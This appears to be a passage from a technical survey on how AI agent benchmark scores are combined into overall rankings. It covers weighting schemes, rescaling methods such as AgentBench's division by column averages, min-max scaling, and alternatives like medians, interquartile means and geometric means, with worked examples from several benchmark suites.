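$$A_a - A_b = (wc + (1-w)B_a) - (wc + (1-w)B_b) = (1-w)(B_a - B_b).$$

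Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.5 tie on TextWorld and ALFWorld, so including these two frameworks shrinks Fable 5's average lead. When every task counts equally, the two frameworks have 18% of the weight, and the lead falls from 4.8 points on the other 100 tasks to 3.9 on all 122. Weighting the frameworks equally raises their share to 40%, and the lead then falls from 5.4 points over the other three frameworks to 3.2 over all five.

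A column of zeros shrinks the gaps in the same way. Among the 26 configurations that score 0 in ALFWorld, it reduces every difference by 10% with task weights and by 20% with framework weights. Unlike a saturated column, which raises the average, a column of zeros lowers it. Adding an easy environment to a suite can therefore make the models look both better and more alike, although their abilities haven't changed.

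A column in which the top models tie can still separate them from others. At medium effort, o3 completes 88.3% of its ALFWorld chores, which lowers its overall average by 1.2 points relative to the seven models that lead that column. Dropping ALFWorld because the best models have saturated it would remove this difference and much larger ones lower in the table.

### Counting one skill several times

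When every column has equal weight, the overall average depends on how the tasks are divided into columns. ScienceWorld's tasks could easily be split by subject into three columns of ten. The table would then have seven columns, and ScienceWorld would count three times as much as any other framework, with its share of the average rising from 20% to 43%. In the comparison above, o1 would go from 6.7 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9 points ahead, even though both models' task scores would stay the same.

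Task weighting avoids this problem because splitting a column doesn't change the number of tasks. But near-duplicate tasks each count in full, so together they can get too much weight. In TALES, the nine versions of Simon Says get 7.4% of the task weight, almost as much as all of TextWorld. Framework weighting limits the effect of duplicates within a column, but not the effect of related columns. TextWorldExpress reimplements many kinds of game from TextWorld, and together the two get 21% of the weight under task weighting and 40% under framework weighting.

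One remedy is to group related tasks and choose a weight for each group. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) gives each task a weight of one divided by the number of tasks in its group, so every group counts equally. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents learn unfamiliar games, gives its 5 "challenge" games a weight of 3 each and its 15 other games a weight of 1 each, so both groups have a total weight of 15. These weights are as debatable as any others, but readers can see the choice and substitute their own.

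The other remedy is to use a formula that corrects for duplicates automatically. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, worried that the growing number of benchmarks made accidental cherry-picking more likely. Their method, Nash averaging, is based on a game in which one player picks a model and the other picks a task. The first player gains the model's score on the task, and the second loses the same amount. The task player's best strategy assigns each task a probability, which becomes its weight. An exact copy of a task gives that player no new option, so adding it doesn't change any model's rating. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) calls this property clone invariance and argues that it lets researchers include all their data without curating it first.

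*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging may base its ratings on only a few tasks, even when results for many more are available, and that it gives researchers no way to weight a task more heavily because it matters more. The second objection seems especially strong for agents. If a company's customer-service requests are mostly refunds, its benchmark should contain many similar refund tasks, and a method that ignores the repetition would discard useful information. For a general suite like TALES, it is harder to see why the ability to repeat instructions should count nine times.

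### Compensation and mixed units

In a weighted average, a high score in one column can make up for a low score in another, which the literature on rankings calls compensation. The ratio of two columns' weights determines how many points in one make up for a point lost in the other. Suppose one model fails every ALFWorld chore and another completes them all. With TALES's task weights, the first model can make up the difference by scoring 40 points more than the second in ScienceWorld or 22 more in Jericho. With equal framework weights, it would need 100 more points in either, which is impossible in Jericho because no model scores above 25 there within 100 steps.

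Whether this is acceptable depends on how someone will use the model. A model's weakness at chores matters little to someone who can choose a different model for each job, but someone who needs a single agent for both chores and science may rule out o1 because of its 28.3% in ALFWorld, whatever it scores elsewhere. Rofin and colleagues raise the same doubt about language benchmarks in general, and it is one reason some researchers prefer other ways of combining scores.

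An average can also hide the effects of a change to an agent when gains in some domains offset losses in others. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for shortening an agent's history on 260 office and computing tasks. The method cut the number of tokens by 73%, and the average score fell by only 0.4 points. But the score fell by about two points in three of the four domains (code, office work and web tasks) and rose by 4.5 in security. A user with no security tasks would therefore see a larger drop than the average suggests. Weighting the domains equally would hardly change the average, which would fall by 0.3 points instead of 0.4, because each domain has between 50 and 80 tasks.

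Letting a high score in one environment offset a low score in another makes sense only if the columns use comparable units. If one environment reports success as a fraction between 0 and 1 and another as a percentage, the percentage column will have a hundred times the influence in a plain average. Putting every column on a scale from 0 to 100 solves only part of the problem. In AgentBench, an F1 score of 50 and a success rate of 50% still describe different things, and AgentBench also adjusts its weights for differences in typical scores.

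Multiplying a column's scores by a constant has the same effect on gaps in the overall average as multiplying the column's weight by that constant. If Cui and colleagues had rescaled the Jericho scores so that the 58.2 points the walkthrough earns in 100 steps counted as 100, every gap in that column would have counted 1.7 times as much, even with the published weights unchanged.

### Lessons from composite indicators

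Economists and statisticians have studied this problem for decades, because indices of human development and university quality also combine different kinds of scores. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) distinguishes the nominal weights that an index's designers publish from the influence each variable actually has on the index.

The paper illustrates the difference with a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, each with a third of the weight. Suppose the three scores are unrelated, and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 7 for publications and 1 for each of the others. The paper measures a score's influence by its squared correlation with the final rating, which is 7/9, or 78%, for publications. The paper gives 1/63 for each of the others, but its own general formula gives 1/9, or 11%, and the three shares then add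 up to 100% as they should. Even with the corrected figure, publications have seven times the influence of teaching, despite the equal weights.

Even if the dean rescales the three scores to have the same variance, correlations between them can still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other and not at all with publications, the squared correlation with the final rating is 66% for each of them and 23% for publications. Two related scores reinforce each other, as TextWorld and TextWorldExpress can in an average of frameworks.

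Paruolo and colleagues then examined six real indices. To allow for relationships that aren't a straight line, they measured a variable's influence by how much the variance of the index would fall, on average, if that variable were held fixed. In the 2008 Times Higher Education ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had 20% of the nominal weight but only 9% of the total influence. In a sustainability index, two groups of variables had equal weights, but fixing one would have removed about two thirds of the variance and fixing the other less than a tenth. The groups were negatively correlated, so countries that did well in one often did badly in another.

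The 2009 Human Development Index had the opposite problem. Its designers gave income three times the weight of school enrolment, but all four variables had about the same influence on the index. Countries that did well on one variable tended to do well on the others, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". The index would have ranked the countries in much the same order with different weights.

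Across all 76 configurations in the TALES table, models that are strong in one environment tend to be strong in the others. Even Jericho, with its narrow range of scores, has a squared correlation of 0.84 with the TALES score. Among the top ten models, the columns agree less, and a column with more weight doesn't necessarily have more influence on the overall score. ScienceWorld has nearly twice the weight of TextWorldExpress, but its squared correlation with the TALES score is 0.17, compared with 0.62 for TextWorldExpress. Ten models are too few for precise estimates, but the difference is large.

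Designers can't always fix such a mismatch by changing the weights. For five of the indices, Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each variable its stated influence. In four, at least one weight would have to be negative, so a country could raise its score by getting worse at something. The same could happen in a benchmark suite with strongly correlated environments. Publishing how much each column influences the ranking would be better than promising that all columns matter equally.

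### The case for the plain average

Despite these problems, the plain average is useful in practice because readers can recalculate it from the published table, see which columns produced a gap, and try other weights. All the TALES comparisons in this section needed only the printed scores and the number of tasks per framework.

A model's average also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested, so adding a third model can't reverse the order of two others. This matters to a company that has chosen between two models and would not want a third developer's new release to reverse the result. Rofin and colleagues tested for such reversals on two language benchmarks. They started with two randomly chosen systems, added others one at a time, and counted how often a new system changed the order of the original pair. With the arithmetic mean, the order never changed. With the Borda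 count, a voting rule that awards points for each system's rank on each task, it changed about eight times per run on one benchmark and five on the other.

In many tables, reasonable changes to the weights also make little difference. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how models use financial tools, averages nine metrics. A language model judges six of them, so its scores have 67% of the weight. Cutting that share to 50% swapped only one pair of adjacent models in the ranking of 13 and left the top three unchanged. Removing any single metric had no larger effect. The judge's extra weight therefore didn't decide the ranking, though this doesn't show that the judge is accurate.

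The top of the TALES table is nearly as stable. With equal framework weights, the same seven configurations stay in the top seven, and the only change in their order is that Claude Opus 4.6 moves just ahead of GPT-5.4. Rankings change more further down, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 rises from twelfth to eighth. Reweighting matters most for models whose scores are uneven across frameworks, such as o1.

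A plain average is the right summary when each unit has the same value and all the scores are on the same scale. If a company needs an agent for 260 equally valuable jobs that each either succeed or fail, the task-weighted success rate is the share of the work the agent will complete. No adjustment for difficulty, spread or overlap would improve on it. Huang points out that the unadjusted score is valid for the mix of tasks in the benchmark, and that problems begin when readers apply it to a different mix.

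Cui and colleagues defend their task weights by comparing TALES to an exam. Exams often have many accessible questions and some hard ones that separate the best students. Similarly, the 68 tasks outside Jericho make up most of the available points in TALES, and the Jericho points take far more effort to earn. The comparison also explains why they don't give harder games extra credit. An exam can give easy and hard questions one mark each, and the total is still easy to understand.

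The comparison is weaker as a defence of the particular weights. An examiner can decide how many marks each subject deserves, but Jericho's 44% seems to reflect the size of an existing collection, from which Cui and colleagues left out two games because of software errors. If the collection had been half as large, Jericho's weight would have fallen to 28% without anyone judging interactive fiction less important. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the overall score depends on the mix of tasks and publish the framework scores for that reason. They will also issue a new major version number whenever the tasks or scoring change, so readers will know not to compare averages across versions.

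## Rescaling scores and choosing weights

A benchmark's designers can keep the arithmetic mean and change what goes into it. They can rescale each column before averaging, or give the columns different weights. For ranking models, the two are the same operation. Suppose the designers pick a lower reference point $L_j$ for column $j$, which becomes 0, and an upper one $U_j$, which becomes 1:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}-L_j}{U_j-L_j}.$$

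The difference between two models' averages is then

$$\sum_j \frac{w_j}{U_j-L_j}\,(s_{aj}-s_{bj}).$$

Subtracting $L_j$ shifts every model's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the differences between models. Only the distance between the two reference points affects the comparison, and a raw point counts for more when that distance is smaller.

### How AgentBench corrected its average

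When Liu and colleagues tested 27 models on AgentBench's eight environments in 2023, the average scores ran from 3.5 to 30.7. The lowest was for lateral thinking puzzles, in which the agent works out a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions. The highest was for Web Shopping, an adaptation of WebShop. In a plain mean, Web Shopping had an eighth of the weight but supplied 28% of the points. Liu and colleagues thought this unsuitable, so they divided each column by its average over the tested models, $m_j$, before taking the mean:

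$$\text{Overall}_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\frac{s_{ij}}{m_j}.$$

The average model scores 1 by construction. GPT-4 came first with 4.01, and an agent with 100 in every column would score 10.1.

The correction reverses the order of Llama 2 70B and OpenChat 13B:

| | Column average | Llama 2 70B | OpenChat 13B | Llama's lead | Lead ÷ column average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 10.8 | 9.7 | 15.3 | −5.6 | −0.52 |
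| Database | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.3 | +0.7 | +0.05 |
| Knowledge graph | 13.9 | 8.0 | 5.5 | +2.5 | +0.18 |
| Card game | 12.0 | 21.3 | 0.1 | +21.2 | +1.77 |
| Puzzles | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Household chores | 13.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 | +0.15 |
| Web Shopping | 30.7 | 5.6 | 46.9 | −41.3 | −1.35 |
| Web browsing | 11.6 | 19.0 | 15.0 | +4.0 | +0.34 |
| Mean of the eight | | 9.8 | 11.9 | −2.1 | +0.08 |

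OpenChat leads Llama by 11.9 to 9.8 in the plain mean, but Llama leads by 0.78 to 0.70 in the corrected one. OpenChat's 41-point lead in Web Shopping outweighs everything else in the plain mean, but after the correction it counts for less than Llama's 21-point lead in the card game.

Dividing by the average gives every column the same mean but not the same spread, and a column's influence on the ranking depends on its weight times its spread. After rescaling, the card game's standard deviation is 1.56 and Web Shopping's is 0.77, so the ranking still depends heavily on the card game.

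### What dividing by the average costs

The formula gives the most weight to the column with the lowest scores. The puzzles get 35% of the total weight on raw points and Web Shopping gets 4%, so a point in the puzzles counts nearly nine times as much as one in Web Shopping.

Vicuna 13B scored 8.0 in the puzzles, which accounts for 31% of its overall score of 0.93. Llama 2 13B, which has the same underlying model but was trained differently to follow instructions, scored 0 in the puzzles and 0.77 overall. Liu and colleagues took Vicuna's lead as evidence that high-quality data for instruction training makes better agents. Without the puzzles, Llama 2 13B would lead by 0.88 to 0.74. The conclusion may still be right, but these overall scores are weak evidence for it.

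Dividing by a small number also magnifies the effect of chance. The test set has 50 puzzles, so solving one more adds 2 points to the column and 0.07 to the overall score. That 0.07 is almost the whole gap between Llama 2 70B and OpenChat 13B.

A strict parser or a short step budget can lower a column's average even if the tasks aren't difficult in an interesting way, and the formula then raises the column's weight. In the puzzles, 82.5% of episodes ended at the turn limit or in repetition, so a longer limit might have raised the average and reduced the column's weight.

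The average also depends on which models were tested. Nineteen of the 27 were open and averaged 1.3 on the puzzles, while the eight commercial models averaged 8.5.

### Weights that go out of date

Liu and colleagues fixed the weights so that later studies could compare their results with the original ones. Fixed weights also prevent a new model from changing the order of two old ones, but they remain based on the models of 2023.

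*Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) applied the same weights a year later to eight newer models, including Sabiá-3. The average card-game score had risen from 12.0 to 53.2, and the average Web Shopping score from 30.7 to 54.1. The two tasks were now about equally easy, but a point in the card game still counted 2.6 times as much as a point in Web Shopping.

The choice of weights changes whether Sabiá-3 or GPT-4o mini scores higher. With the 2023 weights, GPT-4o mini leads 3.1 to 2.9, and 30% of its score comes from the card game, where it scored 89.0. With weights based on the averages of the eight newer models, Sabiá-3 leads 1.12 to 1.08. Both gaps are small, so neither is good evidence that one model is the better agent. Refitting the weights also doesn't solve the puzzle problem, because the puzzles' share of the weight rises from 35% to 43%.

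By October 2025, some of AgentBench's creators were using a plain mean again. *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for five of AgentBench's eight environments, in a version that uses function calls. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 73.6, 70.1, 63.4, 45.3 and 34.6, and its reported average of 57.4 is the plain mean of these scores.

The old objection to a plain mean is weaker here. Across the table's eight configurations of commercial models, the column averages range from 34.0 to 64.1, a less than twofold difference. Dividing each column by its average would not change the ranking of the eight. Web Shopping, which once dominated the mean, now has the lowest column average. Much of this drop is probably due to the scoring rule, since the 2023 column used WebShop's partial reward and the new one uses the success rate.

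For five open models, the table still uses the old rule, with shopping rewards copied from earlier papers and marked with an asterisk. One of these models, AgentLM-70B, averages 51.4, ahead of DeepSeek-R1's 49.3. But its shopping score is a reward of 64.9, while DeepSeek-R1's is a success rate of 31.0. DeepSeek-R1 has the higher average over the other four columns, 53.9 to 48.1. Rescaling the whole shopping column wouldn't help, because the two kinds of score would need different reference points.

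### Reference points outside the table

Designers can avoid depending on the tested models by taking their reference points from elsewhere. These are the main choices, with the weights that they imply when the designers otherwise weight the columns equally:

| Reference | Rescaled score | Weight on a raw point is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline $h_j$ | $s_{ij}/h_j$ | $1/h_j$ |
| Known or estimated optimum $C_j$ | $s_{ij}/C_j$ | $1/C_j$ |
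| Random play $r_j$ to expert play $e_j$ | $(s_{ij}-r_j)/(e_j-r_j)$ | $1/(e_j-r_j)$ |
| Weak system $B_j$ to strong system $I_j$ | $(s_{ij}-B_j)/(I_j-B_j)$ | $1/(I_j-B_j)$ |

A human baseline is easy to understand, but the rescaled score depends on which people the researchers choose. *Learn2Play Bench* recruited between 21 and 30 college students for each of its 20 games. Each student's best score, averaged over all participants, was 43.6 out of 100. The average for the top student in each game, who may be a different person each time, was 84.3. Claude Opus 5, running in the Claude Code harness, scored 81.8, which is 188% of the average student's score and 97% of the top students' average.

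Dividing each game's score by the human score would also give more weight to games that people find hard. Some of those games might be easy for an agent, such as those that need long calculations.

Using the best possible score as a reference doesn't require recruiting human players, but designers often don't know what that score is. *Learn2Play Bench* has an exact reference score, backed by a solver or a proof, for 14 of its games. Two other references are only partly proved, and four are estimates from a search or a cap on the score. Three of those four are for "challenge" games, which have triple weight, so estimated references affect a third of the overall score but only a fifth of the games. If the estimate for one challenge game were 25% too high, every gap between agents' rescaled scores in that game would shrink by a fifth, as if the game's weight were 2.4 instead of 3.

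Zhang and colleagues' *AutoEnv* divides each reward by an estimated maximum, using a function written by a coding agent to make the estimate. Readers can tell that an estimate is too low when a score passes 100%, as GPT-5's did in the trading game. An estimate that is too high is harder to detect because it only makes the agents look weaker. Even an exact maximum can be a poor reference if nobody can reach it within the step budget, as in much of Jericho at 100 steps.

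Subtracting a floor removes the credit an agent would get without doing anything. On τ-bench, a do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and roughly 6% on the retail tasks. Suppose another agent scores 50% on both. If the do-nothing score becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 100, that agent gets 19 in airline and 47 in retail. The GPT-4o agent, which scores 35% in airline, would get −5.

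The floor also affects rankings, because after rescaling each raw airline point counts 1.6 times and each raw retail point counts 1.06 times. That makes sense if the 38-point airline floor leaves less room to show ability, but it also magnifies any noise in the airline scores.

### Measuring the gap between two systems

In *CoEvoBench*, where language models try to improve other agents, the weak reference system is an untuned model with a minimal harness. The strong one is the version of the same model that its developer trained to follow instructions, with a better harness. If $g_b = I_b - B_b$ is the gap between them on benchmark $b$, the weights are

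$$w_b = \frac{1/g_b}{\sum_k 1/g_k}.$$

With these weights, the share of the total gap that a system closes is equal to the average share it closes on the five benchmarks:

$$\frac{\sum_b w_b\,(s_b-B_b)}{\sum_b w_b\,g_b} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_b \frac{s_b-B_b}{g_b}.$$

This follows because each $w_b g_b$ is the same number. For the target model Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-6 Astra closed 80% of the gap on software repair, 50% on terminal tasks, 114% on AppWorld (a set of tasks in simulated apps), 75% on customer service and 96% on function calling, which averages to 83%. The 114% means the agent GPT-6 Astra built beat the strong reference system on AppWorld, and the excess over 100% partly offsets the low score on terminal tasks.

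The weights matter most for explaining GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5. Customer service accounts for 40% of the 7.0-point lead in the weighted average, but would account for 69% of a 10.9-point lead in a plain mean. The order of all five models is the same either way.

Weights based on inverse gaps are sensitive to the choice of reference systems. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller target model, MiniCPM5-2B, AppWorld's weight rose from 22% to 36% and function calling's fell from 29% to 16%, even though the tasks were the same. The smaller model's strong reference system scored only 15.7 on AppWorld, compared with 33.3 for the larger model's, so the gap was smaller and AppWorld received more weight.

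One way to rescale a score is to measure how much of the gap between a weak and a strong reference system the agent closed. If the strong system barely beat the weak one in some environment, that environment could account for nearly all of the agent's average. GPT-6 Astra, for example, closed 137% of the small gap on AppWorld but only 9% of the gap on terminal tasks. Its average was 64%, and AppWorld supplied 43% of that average.

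Setting weights by hand avoids such accidents, but the weights need to be justified. *Learn2Play Bench* gives its five challenge games triple weight, which raises their share of the score from a quarter to half. The designers picked those games after pilot runs with several agents, so the weights also depend partly on how earlier models performed. Different pilot agents might have struggled with other games.

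### Min–max scaling and the effect of a new model

Sometimes no outside reference point is available, and higher scores are better in some columns and worse in others. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten open models on four prediction contests from the website Kaggle. In each contest, the agent gets a table of data, trains a predictor and submits its predictions.

Some contests use AUC, which measures how well the predictor ranks cases, and a higher score is better. Others use RMSE, which measures the typical size of the errors, and a lower score is better. Pinchuk reverses the sign of the RMSE scores and then gives the best model in each contest 1 and the worst 0:

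$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}-\min_k s_{kj}}{\max_k s_{kj}-\min_k s_{kj}}.$$

This puts every contest on the same scale, but it also gives the gap between best and worst the same weight in every contest. In one contest with a limit of 1,200 seconds, the best error was 0.05619, and many models were within a few ten-thousandths of it, a difference of less than 1%. In another, GLM 4.7 Flash's error was 64% higher than the best. If the weakest model in the closer contest is also in the main group, it scores 0 because of a trivial difference in error.

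An unusually weak model has the opposite effect. In a contest about bank customers, the best AUC was 0.928 and Nemotron 3 Nano's was 0.813. If that was the lowest score, a gap of 0.005 between two other models becomes 0.04 after rescaling. Without Nemotron, and with a lowest score of 0.920, the same gap would become 0.63.

Pinchuk points out that the scores are relative because they depend on the observed range. One consequence is that a new model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose three models have these scores in two environments:

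| Model | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Plain mean | Min–max mean | Min–max mean after adding D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 55 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| B | 50 | 58 | 54 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 | 40 | 20 | – | 0.00 |

Adding D to the table moves B ahead of A, although neither model's scores have changed. D extends the range in Environment 1 from 20 points to 60, so A's ten-point lead there shrinks from 0.50 to 0.17 after rescaling. The range in Environment 2 stays at 18 points, so B's eight-point lead there remains 0.44.

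Dividing scores by column averages, as in AgentBench, would move the weights the other way if the researchers recalculated them. D's zero lowers the average in Environment 1, so points there would count for more, and A would stay ahead. The same weak model changes the weights under both methods, and nothing about D suggests which change is better.

In TML-bench, Pinchuk ran every contest with time limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, rescaled the scores separately for each limit, and kept each model's best rescaled score. In the bank contest, MiniMax M2.1 had the best AUC at 240 seconds, 0.9267, which was rescaled to 1. An AUC of 0.9275 at 1,200 seconds would be better but would be rescaled to slightly less than 1, because the best AUC at that limit was 0.928.

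### Weights from intended use

A company that knows what it will use an agent for can choose weights without any of these reference points. If the columns are success rates, it is natural to weight each kind of task by its share of the work. In the 2025 AgentBench results, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 70.1 on database tasks and 45.3 on operating-system tasks, while DeepSeek-R1 scores 60.4 and 53.6. For a company that needs only these two kinds of task, DeepSeek-R1 is the better choice if operating-system tasks are more than 54% of the work.

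Shares of the work are enough only if all the tasks have the same value. Let $n_j$ be the number of tasks of kind $j$, $v_j$ the gain from completing one, and $c_j$ the cost of a failure. If $p_{aj}$ and $p_{bj}$ are the two models' success rates, the difference in total value is

$$\sum_j n_j\,(v_j+c_j)\,(p_{aj}-p_{bj}).$$

Suppose the company has 700 database requests a month worth $1 each and 300 operating-system jobs worth $5 each, and failures cost nothing. Weighting by number of tasks gives the operating-system jobs 30% of the weight and puts Claude Sonnet 4 ahead. Weighting by value raises their share to 68% and puts DeepSeek-R1 ahead, with $1,227 of completed work a month to Claude's $1,170. If each failed database request also cost $1 to clean up, Claude would lead by $11.

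A company that can choose a model for each job doesn't need an average. If failures cost nothing, it would earn $1,295 by using Claude for the database requests and DeepSeek-R1 for the rest.

These calculations assume that the benchmark's tasks resemble the company's own. They also require success rates, since a progress score has no fixed dollar value.

### How far the weights can move

Most readers know their weights only roughly, so it helps to calculate where the order changes. Take a column in which model $a$ trails model $b$. Let $d$ be $a$'s lead in that column, which is negative, and let $r$ be its average lead over the other columns. If the others share the remaining weight equally, the models tie when the column's weight is

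$$w^{*} = \frac{r}{r-d}.$$

For Llama 2 70B and OpenChat 13B, $d$ is −41.3 in Web Shopping and $r$ is 3.5, so the tie comes at 7.9%. The same calculation for the other two AgentBench comparisons gives:

| Model | Leads | As long as | Has a weight below | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | OpenChat 13B | Web Shopping | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Sabiá-3 | GPT-4o mini | the card game | 9.3% | 12.5% |
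| Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | operating-system tasks | 59% | 20% |

The first two rankings change under weights that reasonable people might choose. Claude Sonnet 4's lead is much safer for a general comparison, because one of the five columns would have to get almost three fifths of the weight for the lead to disappear. The lead is less safe for the company with only database and operating-system work.

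The min–max reversal has the same explanation. A leads B when Environment 1 has more than 44% of the weight on raw scores. It has 50% in the plain mean and 47% under min–max scaling with three models. Adding D cuts its weight to 23%, which puts B ahead.

Changing one weight at a time can miss the effect of several smaller changes together. A broader test is to find the share of all possible ways to divide the weight among the columns that put each model ahead. If all divisions are equally likely, Claude Sonnet 4 beats DeepSeek-R1 in about 97% of them, while OpenChat 13B beats Llama 2 70B in only 61%. Because these percentages include extreme weights that nobody would use and don't account for noise in the scores, they aren't the chance that a model is better.

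A reader with a particular use in mind should consider a realistic range of divisions rather than every possible one. If operating-system tasks will make up between 20% and 40% of the company's work, and all its tasks are equally valuable, Claude Sonnet 4 leads throughout the range. If the estimate is between 40% and 60%, the range includes the tie at 54%, and a better forecast of the workload would help more than another way of averaging.

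## Medians, geometric means, rankings and fitted ability scores

Rescaling the columns and changing their weights both keep the arithmetic mean. Researchers can also replace the mean with a different rule, and for two closely matched models the choice can decide which one comes out ahead. AutoEnv provides a small example. Zhang and colleagues used six varied environments from their set of 36 to test ways of improving agents, and they also printed the scores of two models without any improvements:

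| Environment | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-ID | 28.58 | 18.22 | −10.36 |
| 19-AS | 32.18 | 42.32 | +10.14 |
| 21-WN | 20.00 | 13.33 | −6.67 |
| 24-MM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 26-TA | 62.73 | 81.67 | +18.94 |
| 33-AD | 66.45 | 73.46 | +7.01 |

Seven ways of summarising these scores give different answers:

| Summary | DeepSeek | Claude | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
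| Arithmetic mean | 35.0 | 38.2 | Claude |
| Environments won | 2 | 3 | Claude |
| Interquartile mean | 34.0 | 34.6 | Claude, barely |
| Median | 30.4 | 30.3 | DeepSeek, barely |
| Average shortfall from a target of 50 (lower is better) | 19.9 | 21.0 | DeepSeek |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Geometric mean without 24-MM | 37.8 | 36.1 | DeepSeek |

Claude leads by 3.2 points on the arithmetic mean of the six environments, but nearly all of that lead comes from 26-TA. Without it, the averages would be 29.5 and 29.4. Over all 36 environments Claude leads by 40.7 to 34.0, so it is probably the better agent for AutoEnv as a whole. The six-environment comparison is useful because it is close enough for the method of combining scores to matter.

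### Medians and interquartile means

The median is the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores if the number of columns is even. DeepSeek's middle scores are 28.58 and 32.18, and Claude's are 18.22 and 42.32. The other four scores affect the median only by being above or below the middle. Neither median would change if Claude scored 100 in both 26-TA and 33-AD or DeepSeek dropped to 0 in 21-WN.

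A median protects the summary from a single extreme score, but it can also hide the column that matters most. GPT-5.6 Terra's median over the five TALES frameworks is its ScienceWorld score, 94.6. Its Jericho score could rise from 14.5 to 94 without changing that median.

Another problem with the median over games is that its expected value depends on the number of runs. The arithmetic mean doesn't have this bias. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues showed the median's bias in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) by training five game-playing algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and looking at what happens when a study has only a few runs. For one algorithm, the median from 5 runs differed from the median from 100 by about a third of the algorithm's average improvement over a rival. A comparison of medians can therefore favour one model just because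 it was run with three seeds and the other with ten.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead. It pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. If $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ are the sorted scores and $n$ is a multiple of four, then

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=n/4+1}^{3n/4} x_{(i)}.$$

Each AutoEnv model has six scores, and a quarter of six is 1.5, so the rule drops the lowest and highest scores and gives the next score at each end half weight. The results are 34.0 for DeepSeek and 34.6 for Claude. These are approximations, because the proper version uses individual runs and the table has only averages.

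Treating single episodes as runs distorts the interquartile mean when rewards are binary. In the Atari study, each run's score was already an average of 100 episodes, but a single episode in a binary environment scores either 0 or 100. If a suite has only binary environments and an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its episodes, the interquartile mean over episodes is 0 when $p$ is below 25%, 100 when $p$ is above 75%, and $100\,(p-0.25)/0.5$ in between. Agents with success rates of 5% and 20% would tie at zero. Averaging each seed's episodes within an environment before trimming avoids most of this distortion.

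Trimming also changes what a suite measures. In TALES, 44% of the tasks come from Jericho, and nearly all of a strong model's lowest quarter of scores would probably be on those tasks. The interquartile mean would then discard more than half of the model's Jericho results, even though the best models differ most on Jericho.

### Performance profiles

A performance profile avoids choosing a single number. For every threshold $\tau$, it gives the share of runs that score above $\tau$. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each,

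$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m,\,n}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n}>\tau],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Using the six AutoEnv averages in place of runs gives:

| Environments with a score above | 10 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

DeepSeek clears the low thresholds more often, so someone who needs at least modest performance in many environments might choose it. Someone who needs strong performance in a few environments would choose Claude, which clears the high thresholds more often.

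Several of the other summaries are features of this curve. The area under it is the arithmetic mean, and the median is the threshold at which it falls to one half. The *optimality gap* is how far scores fall below a target on average, with no credit for exceeding it. With a target of 50, DeepSeek's average shortfall is 19.9 and Claude's is 21.0, because Claude's scores above 50 no longer offset its low ones. With a target of 100, the optimality gap is 100 minus the mean, and Claude leads again.

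If one model's curve is never below another's, that model is at least as good on the mean, the median and the interquartile mean. Agarwal and colleagues note that this rarely happens in suites with many tasks. On 55 Atari games, the ranking of eight algorithms depended on the summary statistic. Two of the algorithms scored more than 50 times the human reference on the game *James Bond*. One such score adds about 0.9 to the mean over 55 games, nearly as much as matching the human reference in every game.

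However, a profile doesn't show which two environments Claude scores above 70 in, so a reader who cares about a particular environment still needs the table.

### Geometric means and the floor

The geometric mean multiplies a model's $K$ scores and takes the $K$-th root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms:

$$G_i = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{K} s_{ij}\Big)^{1/K} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ln s_{ij}\Big).$$

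The geometric mean compares ratios instead of differences, so going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 40 to 80. This is why DeepSeek leads across the five AutoEnv environments with scores above zero. Its 28.58 in 1-ID is 57% higher than Claude's score, while Claude's 81.67 in 26-TA is 30% higher than DeepSeek's.

Dividing a column by its own reference score, such as a human baseline, multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same amount, so the choice of baseline can't change the ranking, as it can with an arithmetic mean. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for computer benchmarks in 1986 for this reason.

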